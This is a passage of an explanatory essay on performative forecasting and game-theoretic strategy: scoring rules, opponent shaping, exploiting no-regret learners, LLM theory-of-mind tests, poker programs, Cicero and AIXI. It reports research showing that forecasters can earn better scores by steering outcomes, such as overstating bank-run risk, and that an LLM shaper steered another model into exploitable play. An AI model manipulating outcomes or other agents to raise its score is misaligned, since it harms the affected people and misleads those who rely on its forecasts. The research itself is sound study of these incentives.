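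The proof also fails when people react abruptly. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a Covid forecast. The government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%. An outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. A forecast of 80% therefore leads to no outbreak, and a forecast of 30% leads to one. No forecast is correct, just as no prediction was correct for the box with the red and green lights.

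The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two action forecasts instead: a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both remain correct whatever the government does after reading them. This is guaranteed to work only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the government's decision. If a frightening forecast also made people stay at home voluntarily, the 100% forecast could be wrong too.

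### Calm or panic

Sometimes several forecasts would be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Announcing a 30% chance of a run leads to an actual chance of 24.6%, and announcing 80% leads to 82.1%. Only announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% exactly match the chance that results.

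Suppose the newspaper covers many such banks. If it always announces 10%, a tenth of the banks suffer runs, and if it always announces 90%, nine-tenths do. The newspaper is perfectly calibrated either way. Its expected Brier score is also the same:

- Announcing 10%: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09
- Announcing 90%: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

The forecaster therefore can't use accuracy to decide which forecast to publish, although one leads to nine times as many bank runs as the other. Choosing between them is an action, and like any action it has to be judged by a payoff. A finance minister would choose 10%, and a speculator who had bet against the bank would choose 90%. If the calm forecast were 15% instead of 10%, its expected Brier score would be 0.1275, and a forecaster who cared only about her score would choose the 90% forecast.

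If the minister announced 0%, the chance of a run would fall further, to 8.1%, but the forecast would be false, and depositors might stop believing the newspaper once they noticed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a general dilemma in which forecasters may lose credibility if they use their influence for good ends, but may give up real benefits if they only try to suppress it.

A newspaper that ignores its influence still ends up at one of the two outcomes. Suppose it keeps changing its forecast to match the frequency of runs it has just observed. Its forecasts drift down to 10% if the first is slightly below 60%, and up to 90% if it is slightly above. The first forecast therefore determines whether there is calm or panic, even though nobody has considered which is better.

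### Stable and optimal forecasts

Computer scientists call forecasts that influence their own outcomes *performative*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two standards for them. Let D(p) stand for how likely each outcome y is after somebody announces the forecast p, and let the loss be a measure of error, such as the Brier score. For a single forecast, the definitions are:

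p_stable = the p that minimises the expected loss(p, y) when y follows D(p_stable)

p_optimal = the p that minimises the expected loss(p, y) when y follows D(p)

A stable forecast is the best one when the world it has produced is taken as given. An optimal forecast is the best one when each forecast is judged in the world it would produce. External and policy regret differ in the same way.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Their formulas also fit another of their examples, a bank that charges customers more interest if it thinks they will default. Suppose 70% of a group of risky borrowers would default if the bank forecast a 50% default rate, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the actual rate by a quarter of a point because the borrowers have to pay more.

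| Forecast | True default rate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| **76.7% (stable)** | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| **90% (optimal)** | 80% | 0.170 |
| 100% | 82.5% | 0.175 |

If the bank starts with a forecast of 50% and keeps updating it to the default rate it observes, the forecast rises to 70%, then 75%, then 76.25%, and approaches the stable forecast of 76.7%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that such retraining converges if the outcome isn't too sensitive to the forecast and the loss function is well behaved; otherwise, it may never converge.

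The optimal forecast is wrong by ten points but has a better expected score. If q is the true probability after the announcement, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part measures the forecaster's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Announcing 90% raises the first part from 0 to 0.01 but lowers the second from 0.179 to 0.16, because an 80% default rate is easier to predict than a 76.7% one. The second part falls by more than the first rises, so the bank improves its score by making more of its customers default.

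Honest forecasts can also be needlessly inaccurate. Suppose investors fund a company if the forecast of its success is above 50%, refuse if it is below 50%, and toss a coin if it is exactly 50%. The company succeeds if they fund it and fails if they don't. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.25. Any other forecast would score better, and a forecast of 100% would always come true.

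*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that this can happen even to forecasts that pass much stricter calibration tests. It also proves that a forecaster who randomises, like Foster and Vohra's, can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently if the tests treat nearly equal forecasts alike. This holds even when people react abruptly to the number she draws. For example, if she switched at random between 49.9% and 50%, the box with the lights would flash green after the first and red after the second, so her forecasts of "about 50%" would be right on average. Perdomo's result largely answers Morgenstern's worry about whether correct forecasts are possible, but it doesn't make them useful.

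The loss doesn't have to measure accuracy. If the bank replaced the Brier score with the number of defaults, the best announcement would be 0%. If it used profit, the best announcement would depend on its interest rates. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) showed that a single predictor can provide the best decision rule for many competing goals. The predictor has to learn how outcomes respond to decisions, and someone still has to choose the goal.

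### Can a score discourage steering?

Proper scores reward honesty when the forecaster can't affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that when she can, every strictly proper score sometimes gives an incorrect forecast a better expected score than the only correct one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

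In the bank-run example, a forecast of 100% has the best expected Brier score. That forecast makes the chance of a run 94.6%, so its expected score is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of either 10% or 90%. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore overstate the danger and cause more runs than any honest forecaster would, even if she had nothing against the bank.

The errors can be substantial. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes and found the forecast with the best Brier score in each. On average, these forecasts were a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, about the same as putting one outcome seven percentage points too high and another seven too low. The situations were random mathematical examples, so they don't show how large the errors would be for real forecasters, most of whom have much less influence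 on the outcome.

For yes-or-no questions, a client who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can design a score that makes the highest-scoring forecast almost honest. But the stakes then have to vary enormously. Oesterheld and colleagues say the client might have to offer millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and only a few cents when it is near a half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. Even where the scores work, the forecaster still prefers some correct forecasts to others. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had found the same weakness in proper scores and constructed a simple class of alternatives that, in his model, removes the incentive to manipulate.

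Boeken and colleagues suggest rewarding only the part of the score that measures error. A bank could take two borrowers with the same forecast p and multiply the two differences, (p − y₁) × (p − y₂), where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. If the borrowers' outcomes are independent, the product averages (p − q)², where q is the actual chance of default under that forecast. This average is 0 for the honest forecast of 76.7% and 0.01 for the forecast of 90%, and the bank can no longer improve its score by making defaults more predictable. However, the method requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast, and a particular bank run or war happens only once.

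*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two forecasters compete. Suppose a client must choose between an action with a 50% chance of success and one with a 10% chance. A lone forecaster expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.25 for the first action and 0.09 for the second, so she has a reason to talk him into the worse action. If he instead pays her for the amount by which she beats an equally informed rival, the more predictable action improves both forecasters' scores equally, and she gains nothing by steering him toward it. The paper proves that only this kind of zero-sum competition lets a client get honest forecasts and always take the best action, without the random choices that decision markets need. In a small simulated environment, the competition also removed steering from trained models faster than taking away the incentive to steer did.

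None of these scores helps if the forecaster has another stake in the outcome. In 1919, gamblers bet against the Chicago White Sox in baseball's World Series and paid several of the team's players to lose. Their forecast was better than the public's because they had arranged the result.

CBS News' *Online prediction market traders make millions betting on U.S. military operations* (2026) reports that analysts see suspiciously well-timed bets as a likely sign of insider trading. Someone who learns of an attack in advance and bets on it is only predicting the attack, even if the bet is improper. An official who could order or delay the attack could also steer it, and a winning bet from either person would look the same in the market's records.

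### Shaping how an opponent learns

A player in a game can steer an opponent without publishing anything, because the opponent learns from what the player does. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built this effect into a learning program called LOLA.

An ordinary learning program treats the other player as fixed. It has some adjustable numbers that determine how it plays, and it repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest, which mathematicians call the gradient. If V₁ and V₂ are the two players' expected payoffs, ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to player 1's numbers, and δ is the size of the step, then player 1 changes its numbers by

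δ × ∇₁V₁

LOLA assumes that the opponent is about to take a step like this of its own, with size η, and adds a term for player 1's influence on that step:

δ × ∇₁V₁ + δη × (∇₂V₁) · (∇₁∇₂V₂)

In the new term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much player 1 gains when the opponent's parameters change, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how much player 1 can alter the opponent's update to them. Their product is large if player 1 can steer the opponent's learning in a direction that benefits player 1. Foerster and colleagues contrast LOLA with an earlier method that predicted the opponent's next step and prepared the best response to it. LOLA uses the same prediction to decide how to change that step.

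In the example of two firms choosing how much to produce, when each produces 40,000 units, neither can gain by changing its output a little, so ordinary learners stay there and earn $1.6 million each. The extra term leads a LOLA firm to produce more, because its rival will then learn to produce less. If η is 0.5, the LOLA firm settles at 60,000 units and an ordinary rival at 30,000. These are the same quantities as when the first firm commits to its output in advance, but the LOLA firm reaches them by influencing what its rival learns.

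If both firms use LOLA with the same η, each expects the other to cut its output. Each settles at 48,000 units and earns only $1.15 million. *COLA* (2022) calls this attitude "arrogant" because each LOLA player assumes it can shape a naive opponent and need not adapt to being shaped itself.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, LOLA players help each other. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for cooperating, −2 each for defecting, and 0 and −3 if only one defects. Each player learned five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The average payoffs per round were:

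| | Against an ordinary learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner's payoff** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA's payoff** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

Two ordinary learners almost always ended up defecting. In a separate set of 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA players learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. Tit-for-tat rewards a learning opponent for cooperating, but an ordinary learner's training gives no weight to that effect. Whichever program the opponent used, a player did better by switching to LOLA. A more elaborate version, designed on the assumption that its opponent used LOLA, did worse against LOLA than LOLA did.

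The players in these experiments could see the exact numbers that determined how their opponent played, which real opponents hide. In a harder game, two players collected red and blue coins, and each lost two points when the other took a coin of their colour. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour. LOLA players chose their own colour about 80% of the time when they could see each other's numbers, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them from play. Better forecasts of the opponent made steering more effective, though ordinary learners wouldn't have used them to steer.

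### Earning more than a leader

Against a learner that only keeps its external regret low, a player can sometimes earn more than by committing openly to a strategy as the leader. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows when this is possible. Some of its results assume the learner also nearly always picks the move that would have earned the most so far, as many common programs do.

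Their example has a planner who chooses a row and a learner who chooses a column. With the planner's payoff first, and a small number in their table set to 0.1, the game is:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants to play bottom while the learner plays right. But if he openly committed to playing bottom more than half the time, the learner would choose middle and the planner would get −2. If he committed to playing bottom half the time or less, he would average no more than 0, whichever column the learner chose. The leader's payoff, which is the most the planner can get by committing openly, is therefore 0.

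Suppose instead that they play 100 rounds, and the planner plays top for the first 50. Over those rounds, left would have earned the learner 5 points, right 0 and middle −50, so the learner plays left and the planner gets about 0. The planner then switches to bottom. Left now loses a point per round, so right moves ahead of it after about five rounds. Middle gains a point per round but needs all 50 remaining rounds to catch up with right. The learner therefore plays right for about 45 rounds, and the planner earns 2 points in each, for a total of about 90 points, or 0.9 per round.

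The learner ends with about 0 points, and always choosing the same column wouldn't have earned it more, so its external regret is about zero. But if it had chosen middle every time it chose right, it would have earned 45 points. Computer scientists call this kind of shortfall *swap regret*. Deng and colleagues proved that a planner can't do better than the leader's payoff in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. The same is true of any learner with low external regret if it has only two possible moves, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

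To exploit the learner, the planner needs a plan forecast of how the learner's totals will change over a whole sequence of moves. He also has to find a good sequence. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best one, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The planner can therefore know exactly how the learner reacts and still not know which sequence is best.

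*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping by training pairs of copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, on repeated games with one-word moves. When both copies were ordinary learners, they ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and earned an average of 1 point per round.

In the other experiments, one copy was a shaper. The ordinary learner updated after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated after 100, to maximise its total payoff across all 100. The shaper also received a running count of past results, so it could learn how its moves changed the other model. In the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and matching pennies, it steered its opponent into play that it could exploit. In games where both could gain, including a hunt in which two players catch a stag only if they both go after it, the shaper promoted cooperation.

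The success in matching pennies suggests the ordinary learner was fairly weak, because Deng and colleagues showed that no player can keep profiting from a low-regret learner in that game. The opponent also changed through further training, which most deployed models don't undergo while people are using them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what could happen when companies train models on interactions between models than of what one model could do to another in a single negotiation.

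### Changing the game

A player can also change what the others are able to do or what they gain from it. In the bank-run example, a careful newspaper can avoid panic by announcing 10%, but anyone else whom depositors believe could still make a run likely by announcing 90%. A government could instead guarantee deposits, so that depositors have little reason to rush. Suppose the chance of a run after an announcement of p then becomes 5% plus a fifth of p. An announcement of 90% now leads to only a 23% chance of a run, and the only accurate forecast is 6.25%, whereas 10% and 90% were both accurate without the guarantee.

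Players can make such changes by agreement. Suppose both players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma sign an enforceable contract that fines defectors 3 points. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 2 points and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns −2 and cooperating earns 0. Each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither needs to predict the other's move. Unlike a one-time commitment, which binds only the player who makes it, the contract changes both players' payoffs.

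With three or more players, some can ally against the rest. Von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed a game in which each of three players names one of the others. If two players name each other, they receive half a point each and the third loses a point. Otherwise nobody gains or loses. If everyone chooses at random, each player has a 25% chance of losing a point and an expected payoff of zero. But two players who agree beforehand to name each other will each gain half a point whatever the third does.

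If players can divide their winnings as they like, the third player might promise one of the pair 0.8 points for changing sides and keep 0.2 for herself, instead of losing a point. The abandoned partner can then make a counter-offer. No division is safe, because the player left out can always offer one of the others more than he is getting. Someone who foresaw that the other two were about to form an alliance could therefore make an offer that kept them apart, rather than just prepare for the loss.

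## Do AI systems that forecast an opponent well also play well?

The AI systems that forecast an opponent best are not always the ones that play best. Researchers can ask a language model what its opponent will do next, and separately ask it to make a move. Some models predict the opponent almost perfectly but then choose moves that don't take the prediction into account. Some poker programs have beaten the world's best players without forecasting how any particular player would behave.

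### Predicting rock without playing paper

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think and intend "theory of mind". In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another player will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own play to that player. They argue that most theory-of-mind tests of language models measure only the literal kind, because they are copied from tests for humans, and we assume that a person who can predict someone will use the prediction.

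In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who notices that the opponent always plays rock can earn nearly 1 point per round by playing paper. The table shows how often each player predicted the opponent's move, how far its average score fell short of the best possible, and how far it would have fallen short by making the best response to its own predictions:

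| | Moves predicted | Shortfall per round | Shortfall if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple counting program** | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| **LLaMA-2 70B** | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| **Mixtral 8x7B** | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B)** | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

LLaMA-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but scored about 0.03 points per round, hardly more than a player who chooses at random. The counting program, which tries each move and records the results, predicted about as well and scored 0.92 points per round.

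Riemer and colleagues also told a newer model, LLaMA-3 70B, exactly which move its opponent was about to make. It still fell 0.238 points short per round, or 0.153 with instructions that emphasised maximising its score. The counting program did better without being told the opponent's move. LLaMA-3 70B therefore did not play well even with a perfect forecast of the next move, in a game with three options and known payoffs.

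These models are now old, and the results were already improving within the study. LLaMA-3 fell only 0.121 short when it wrote out its reasoning and had three worked examples. The distilled DeepSeek-R1, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, slightly outplayed the counting program.

DeepSeek-R1 was much better at choosing moves than at predicting its opponent's. The forecasts and the moves came from separate prompts, so the model may have worked out the opponent's habit when choosing a move but not when answering the forecasting question. It also played well against only some opponents. Against one that copied the model's own previous move, it fell 0.906 short, little better than random play.

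### Asking for the forecast first

One remedy for a model that doesn't use its forecast is to make it state the forecast before it chooses. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4 in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, using a game called the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple can go to a football match or the ballet. Each prefers a different one, but both would rather go together than apart. People who play this repeatedly often take turns.

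GPT-4 played ten rounds with a partner that alternated between two options. It kept choosing its own favourite, so their choices matched only every other round. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next choice, it got the pattern right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it was only watching two other players. When it had to predict before choosing, it started alternating too in round 6. The published evidence for this improvement is one short game, so it illustrates the idea but is a poor measure of the effect's size. Some later models need less help. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end of the same kind of game, while LLaMA 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

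Riemer and colleagues tried the same remedy on Mixtral in rock-paper-scissors. With a question-and-answer prompt, giving the model a prediction first cut its shortfall from 0.881 to 0.643. Those predictions were right 92% of the time, and following them would have cut the shortfall to 0.119.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measured how much models lose by not acting on their own estimates of an opponent. Three open models played repeated two-option games against an opponent that chose at random with fixed, hidden probabilities. The researchers trained a simple formula to estimate those probabilities from the model's internal activity just before it moved. The best response to this estimate would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games. LLaMA 3.1 70B covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play.

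A formula that saw only the list of past moves estimated the opponent's probabilities nearly as well as the models' internal activity did, so that activity may have held little more than a count of those moves. But a count was all the models needed, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers asked them for their estimates directly. The models played poorly partly because they chose the option labelled "A" too often, a bias unrelated to strategy. Adding the estimates to the prompt reduced this bias but didn't reliably raise payoffs.

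Longer reasoning seems to help a model use what it knows. Okcu and colleagues calculated how much value the language model in their grid of cells and walls lost when it didn't choose the best move given its apparent beliefs. The loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after the model had reasoned, even though its internal activity then revealed less about where it was. The move it favoured changed 682 times during reasoning, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its answers about its surroundings becoming right or wrong. The result suggests that a model can choose better without knowing more, although the grid had no opponent.

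### Opponents that forecast the model

An opponent that always plays rock is very easy to forecast. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a harder test, a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wants to match the hider's choice, so the game is equivalent to matching pennies. Some of the opponents track the model's habits and respond to them. More sophisticated ones assume that the model is also tracking their habits, and try to anticipate its response.

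Because the opponents are programs, the researchers know the exact probability of each move and what the opponent expects the model to do. They gave 54 decisions from six recorded matches to GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than LLaMA-2 though no longer OpenAI's newest. GPT-5.4 chose the best move 36 times (66.7%) when it had to estimate the opponent's expectations itself, and 52 times (96.3%) when the researchers supplied the true ones. Expectations from other matches didn't produce the same improvement, so GPT-5.4 was using the content of the expectations it was given.

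The model was much worse at inferring this information itself. In a separate set of 24 matches, its estimates of what the opponent expected were typically off by about 16 percentage points, whereas always answering 50% would have been off by about 11. The history did contain useful clues. Given the same moves, a predictor trained on similar matches forecast the opponent's next move with a typical error of 14 points, compared with 24 for GPT-5.4.

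GPT-5.4 could also simulate these opponents when given their exact rules. With those rules and its own notes from round to round, it calculated the probability of the next move almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases. Its difficulty was working out what sort of opponent it faced and what that opponent currently expected.

GPT-5.4 acted on its forecasts, whether they were right or wrong. In another test, all 54 of its choices were the best response to its stated forecast. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model, reported a best move that fitted its prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as the hider but only 394 of 1,000 as the seeker. In both roles, it tended to pick the opposite of the move it predicted, which is correct only for the hider.

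### Has the weak point moved?

Each experiment made either forecasting or choosing a move easy, so the results don't establish that older models couldn't use their forecasts or that newer ones can't form them. A model can forecast an opponent that always plays rock after a few rounds, so nearly all its mistakes have to come from its choice of moves. Hide-and-seek has only two moves, and any forecast on the correct side of 50% leads to the best one. For example, a seeker who puts the chance of "left" at 90% when it is really 55% is still right to look left. Nearly all the mistakes in hide-and-seek therefore have to come from the forecast.

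Comparing results within each kind of test is more informative and suggests that models have improved at using forecasts, though the progress may not extend far beyond simple choices. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap between beliefs and moves largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two options, but reopened when they added a third. In the purchasing simulation described earlier, newer models still often bought far less stock than they needed according to their own forecasts and notes. Recent models seem to act on a forecast when it points to one of two moves, but acting on it remains a weakness separate from forecasting when there are more options or a long series of decisions.

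Whether asking for a forecast first helps also depends on how good the forecast is. In live games of hide-and-seek, Xie and colleagues had models name the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. Against the most sophisticated of the main opponents, GPT-5.4 scored 9 more points per 50-round match as the hider with this format, but showed no clear gain as the seeker. With a similar format, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower as the seeker and 32 lower as the hider against a simple opponent that repeats a move after winning and switches after losing. The two versions of the Qwen experiment also differed in other ways, so the format may not account for all of the drop.

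Training can also produce a model that chooses consistently but forecasts poorly. Xie and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding accurate forecasts and moves that fitted them. Afterwards, over 99% of its moves agreed with what it had just written, but its forecasts were still worse than always forecasting 50%, and it lost about 4 points per match.

### Mistakes that the player's own moves conceal

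A player's own moves also affect the evidence it has to learn from. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026) followed a small reasoning model through 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each game, the model faced one of five opponents, including one that always defects and one that plays tit-for-tat. It was shown the last ten rounds but not told which opponent it faced.

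The model usually formed a belief about its opponent before choosing a move, and a wrong belief could lead it to play badly. In nearly half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, it ended up misjudging its opponent. In 94.6% of those cases, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat at some point in its reasoning and then switched to a wrong answer.

The longer both sides defected, the more the model mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the two opponents look identical in the record. Predicting that the opponent will defect next is correct for either one, so the model's forecasts can stay perfect without exposing the mistake. With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the model would lose 1 point by cooperating once, but tit-for-tat would cooperate in the next round, revealing the difference. Each could then earn 3 points a round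 instead of 1. To identify this opportunity, the model would need to forecast how the opponent would respond to cooperation, not just what it will do next. Finding out how the opponent would respond may require a move that looks bad under the model's current estimate of the opponent.

Failing to identify other opponents does less harm. The model identified an opponent that moved at random only 26% of the time, but gave the best move against it an average probability of 87%. That move is to defect, which the model tended to do anyway when it was unsure.

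In games with hidden cards, AI systems can be weak at both forecasting and playing. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested three open models, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo, on several small games, including Kuhn's three-card poker. The models' stated beliefs were only 16% to 29% of the way from an uninformed guess to the beliefs that equilibrium play would justify. Where the models' moves responded to the situation, Qwen's and Mistral's matched their stated beliefs somewhat more often than chance, but OLMo's did not.

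### Winning at poker without studying the opponent

The strongest poker programs were designed to play well rather than to forecast their opponents. In January 2017 Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won an average of $14.72 in chips per hand, with the larger of the two forced opening bets set at $100.

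*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus's method. Before the match, Libratus played a simplified version of the game against itself, treating similar hands and similar bets as the same. At each decision, it calculated how much more the alternatives would have earned, and shifted towards those with the largest gains. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies of two such learners approach an equilibrium. During a real hand, Libratus used the strategy from self-play as a rough plan and calculated a more detailed one for the situation it had reached.

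The professionals looked for weaknesses in Libratus's strategy, for instance by betting unusual amounts. Each night, Libratus used their bets to select the parts of its strategy that most needed more detail, and then calculated equilibrium play for those parts. It didn't predict what the professionals would do next.

Kuhn's three-card game, in which Flora acts first and Sam second, shows why this works. If Sam plays his equilibrium strategy, he wins at least 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, however Flora plays, and he doesn't need to know anything about her. If she makes a plain mistake, such as calling his bets when she has the lowest card, his average rises to 1/6 of a chip even though he keeps playing the same strategy.

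Sam misses other opportunities, though. Suppose Flora plays her usual strategy except that she always folds a 2 when he bets. His equilibrium strategy still earns him 1/18. If he could forecast her habit, he would bluff every time he had a 1 and she passed, and he would earn 5/18. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because an equal mix of the three moves earns nothing even from an opponent who always plays rock. LLaMA-2 played roughly that mix, which is why an approach that wins at poker did so badly there. In a game as complicated as hold'em, professionals make enough costly mistakes that a program can profit without looking for them.

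Pluribus, also by Brown and Sandholm, extended this approach to six-player tables. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports that Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won an average of about $5 per hand, with the same $100 compulsory bet. The professionals could track each player's tendencies over the 12 days, but Pluribus didn't adapt to theirs. When it looked ahead, it considered only four ways each opponent might continue: following Pluribus's own precomputed plan, or leaning towards folding, calling or raising.

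With more than two players, equilibrium play no longer guarantees against losing on average, as the three-player game with shifting alliances suggests. Pluribus won anyway, but its success may not carry over to games in which players can make agreements, since poker rules forbid players to team up against others.

Riemer and colleagues accept that equilibrium play is a sensible aim when every player is a capable AI system, but they think it wastes opportunities with people, who make mistakes and often want to cooperate. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that a player in a two-player game can depart from equilibrium to exploit an opponent without giving up its guaranteed average payoff, provided that it risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

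### Cicero's model of people and its planner

In the board game Diplomacy, equilibrium play isn't enough. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. They need each other's help to do well, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. The players need shared expectations, like the two drivers choosing a side of the road. A program that learns only by playing copies of itself may develop customs that no human follows.

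Meta's Cicero, which its developers presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022), joined a forecaster to a planner. The team first trained a model on records of human games to imitate the moves people make, given the position and the messages so far. Cicero didn't simply use these predictions. It assumed that each player wants to do well but also tends to behave as people usually do. In a simplified form, with the other players' moves held fixed, its prediction was:

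probability of a move ∝ (how often people make it) × exp(payoff of the move / λ)

The number λ sets how much weight habit gets in the prediction. Suppose people in a given position betray their ally 10% of the time, and betrayal is worth 1 point more than loyalty. If λ is 1, the predicted chance of betrayal rises to 23%. If λ is very large, it stays close to 10%, and if λ is close to zero, it is close to 100%.

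Cicero repeated this calculation for all the players, since each one's payoffs depend on what the others do. It then chose its own move with a much smaller λ, so it could depart from human habits when it found a clearly better move. A separate language model wrote proposals to the other players based on the planned moves, and Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message.

Cicero's developers reported that imitation alone was brittle, because the model could learn misleading connections between what people write and what they do. For example, if friendly messages usually come before support in the records, a model that only imitates may expect support from anyone who writes a friendly message. Cicero also considered what the sender would gain by attacking.

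An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2022), separates forecasting from playing more clearly. It compared an imitator with a planner of this type in a version of Diplomacy without messages. The two predicted human moves equally well, but the planner was a substantially stronger player, so better forecasts of people's moves can't explain the difference.

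In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored an average of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) later organised two dozen more games between Cicero and people, described in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans, mainly through its choice of moves, but it was worse than they were at deception and persuasion.

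## If a forecaster could answer for every possible plan, what would be left?

Cicero needed a planner because its forecaster only predicted what people usually do next. With a perfect plan forecaster, the airline that fears a new rival could submit every plan it can carry out, get back the probability of each outcome, work out the expected payoffs and follow the best plan. The airline would seem to no longer need a strategist.

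The best argument for treating strategy as a kind of forecasting is the possibility of a forecaster that could answer for every possible plan. Its answers would cover bluffs and commitments, since these are parts of plans too. In Kuhn's poker game, Sam wouldn't need to understand why bluffing works if he could ask the forecaster how much he would win by never bluffing, always bluffing or bluffing a third of the time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes planning as reasoning "aimed at predicting which sequence of actions will be most successful".

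The client might not even have to submit the plans one at a time. The company that decides each quarter whether to advertise has about 2.1 billion possible plans for five quarters, but each plan consists of only 31 yes-or-no choices. If the forecaster can answer questions like "Does the best plan start with advertising?", the company can write down the best plan after 31 answers. However, the forecaster can't reliably answer even the first question without working out which plan is best, so it has to do the searching instead of the client.

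### A universal forecaster with a search attached

The best-known formal version of this idea is AIXI, an imaginary agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined two existing theories. Decision theory finds the best action when the probabilities are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction supplies probabilities when they aren't. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simplified definition, which can be written in two lines:

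a_k = arg max over a_k of Σ_{x_k} … max over a_m of Σ_{x_m} [r_k + … + r_m] × W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), added up over every program q that answers the actions a_1 to a_m with x_1 to x_m

AIXI runs for m rounds. In round k, it takes an action a_k, and the world returns x_k, which consists of an observation and a reward r_k.

The second line is the forecaster. Each q is a computer program that might describe how the world works, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The sum includes only programs that would respond to AIXI's actions with exactly the observations and rewards in question. A program's weight halves with every extra bit, so simple explanations count for more. AIXI learns by dropping programs that contradict what it has seen.

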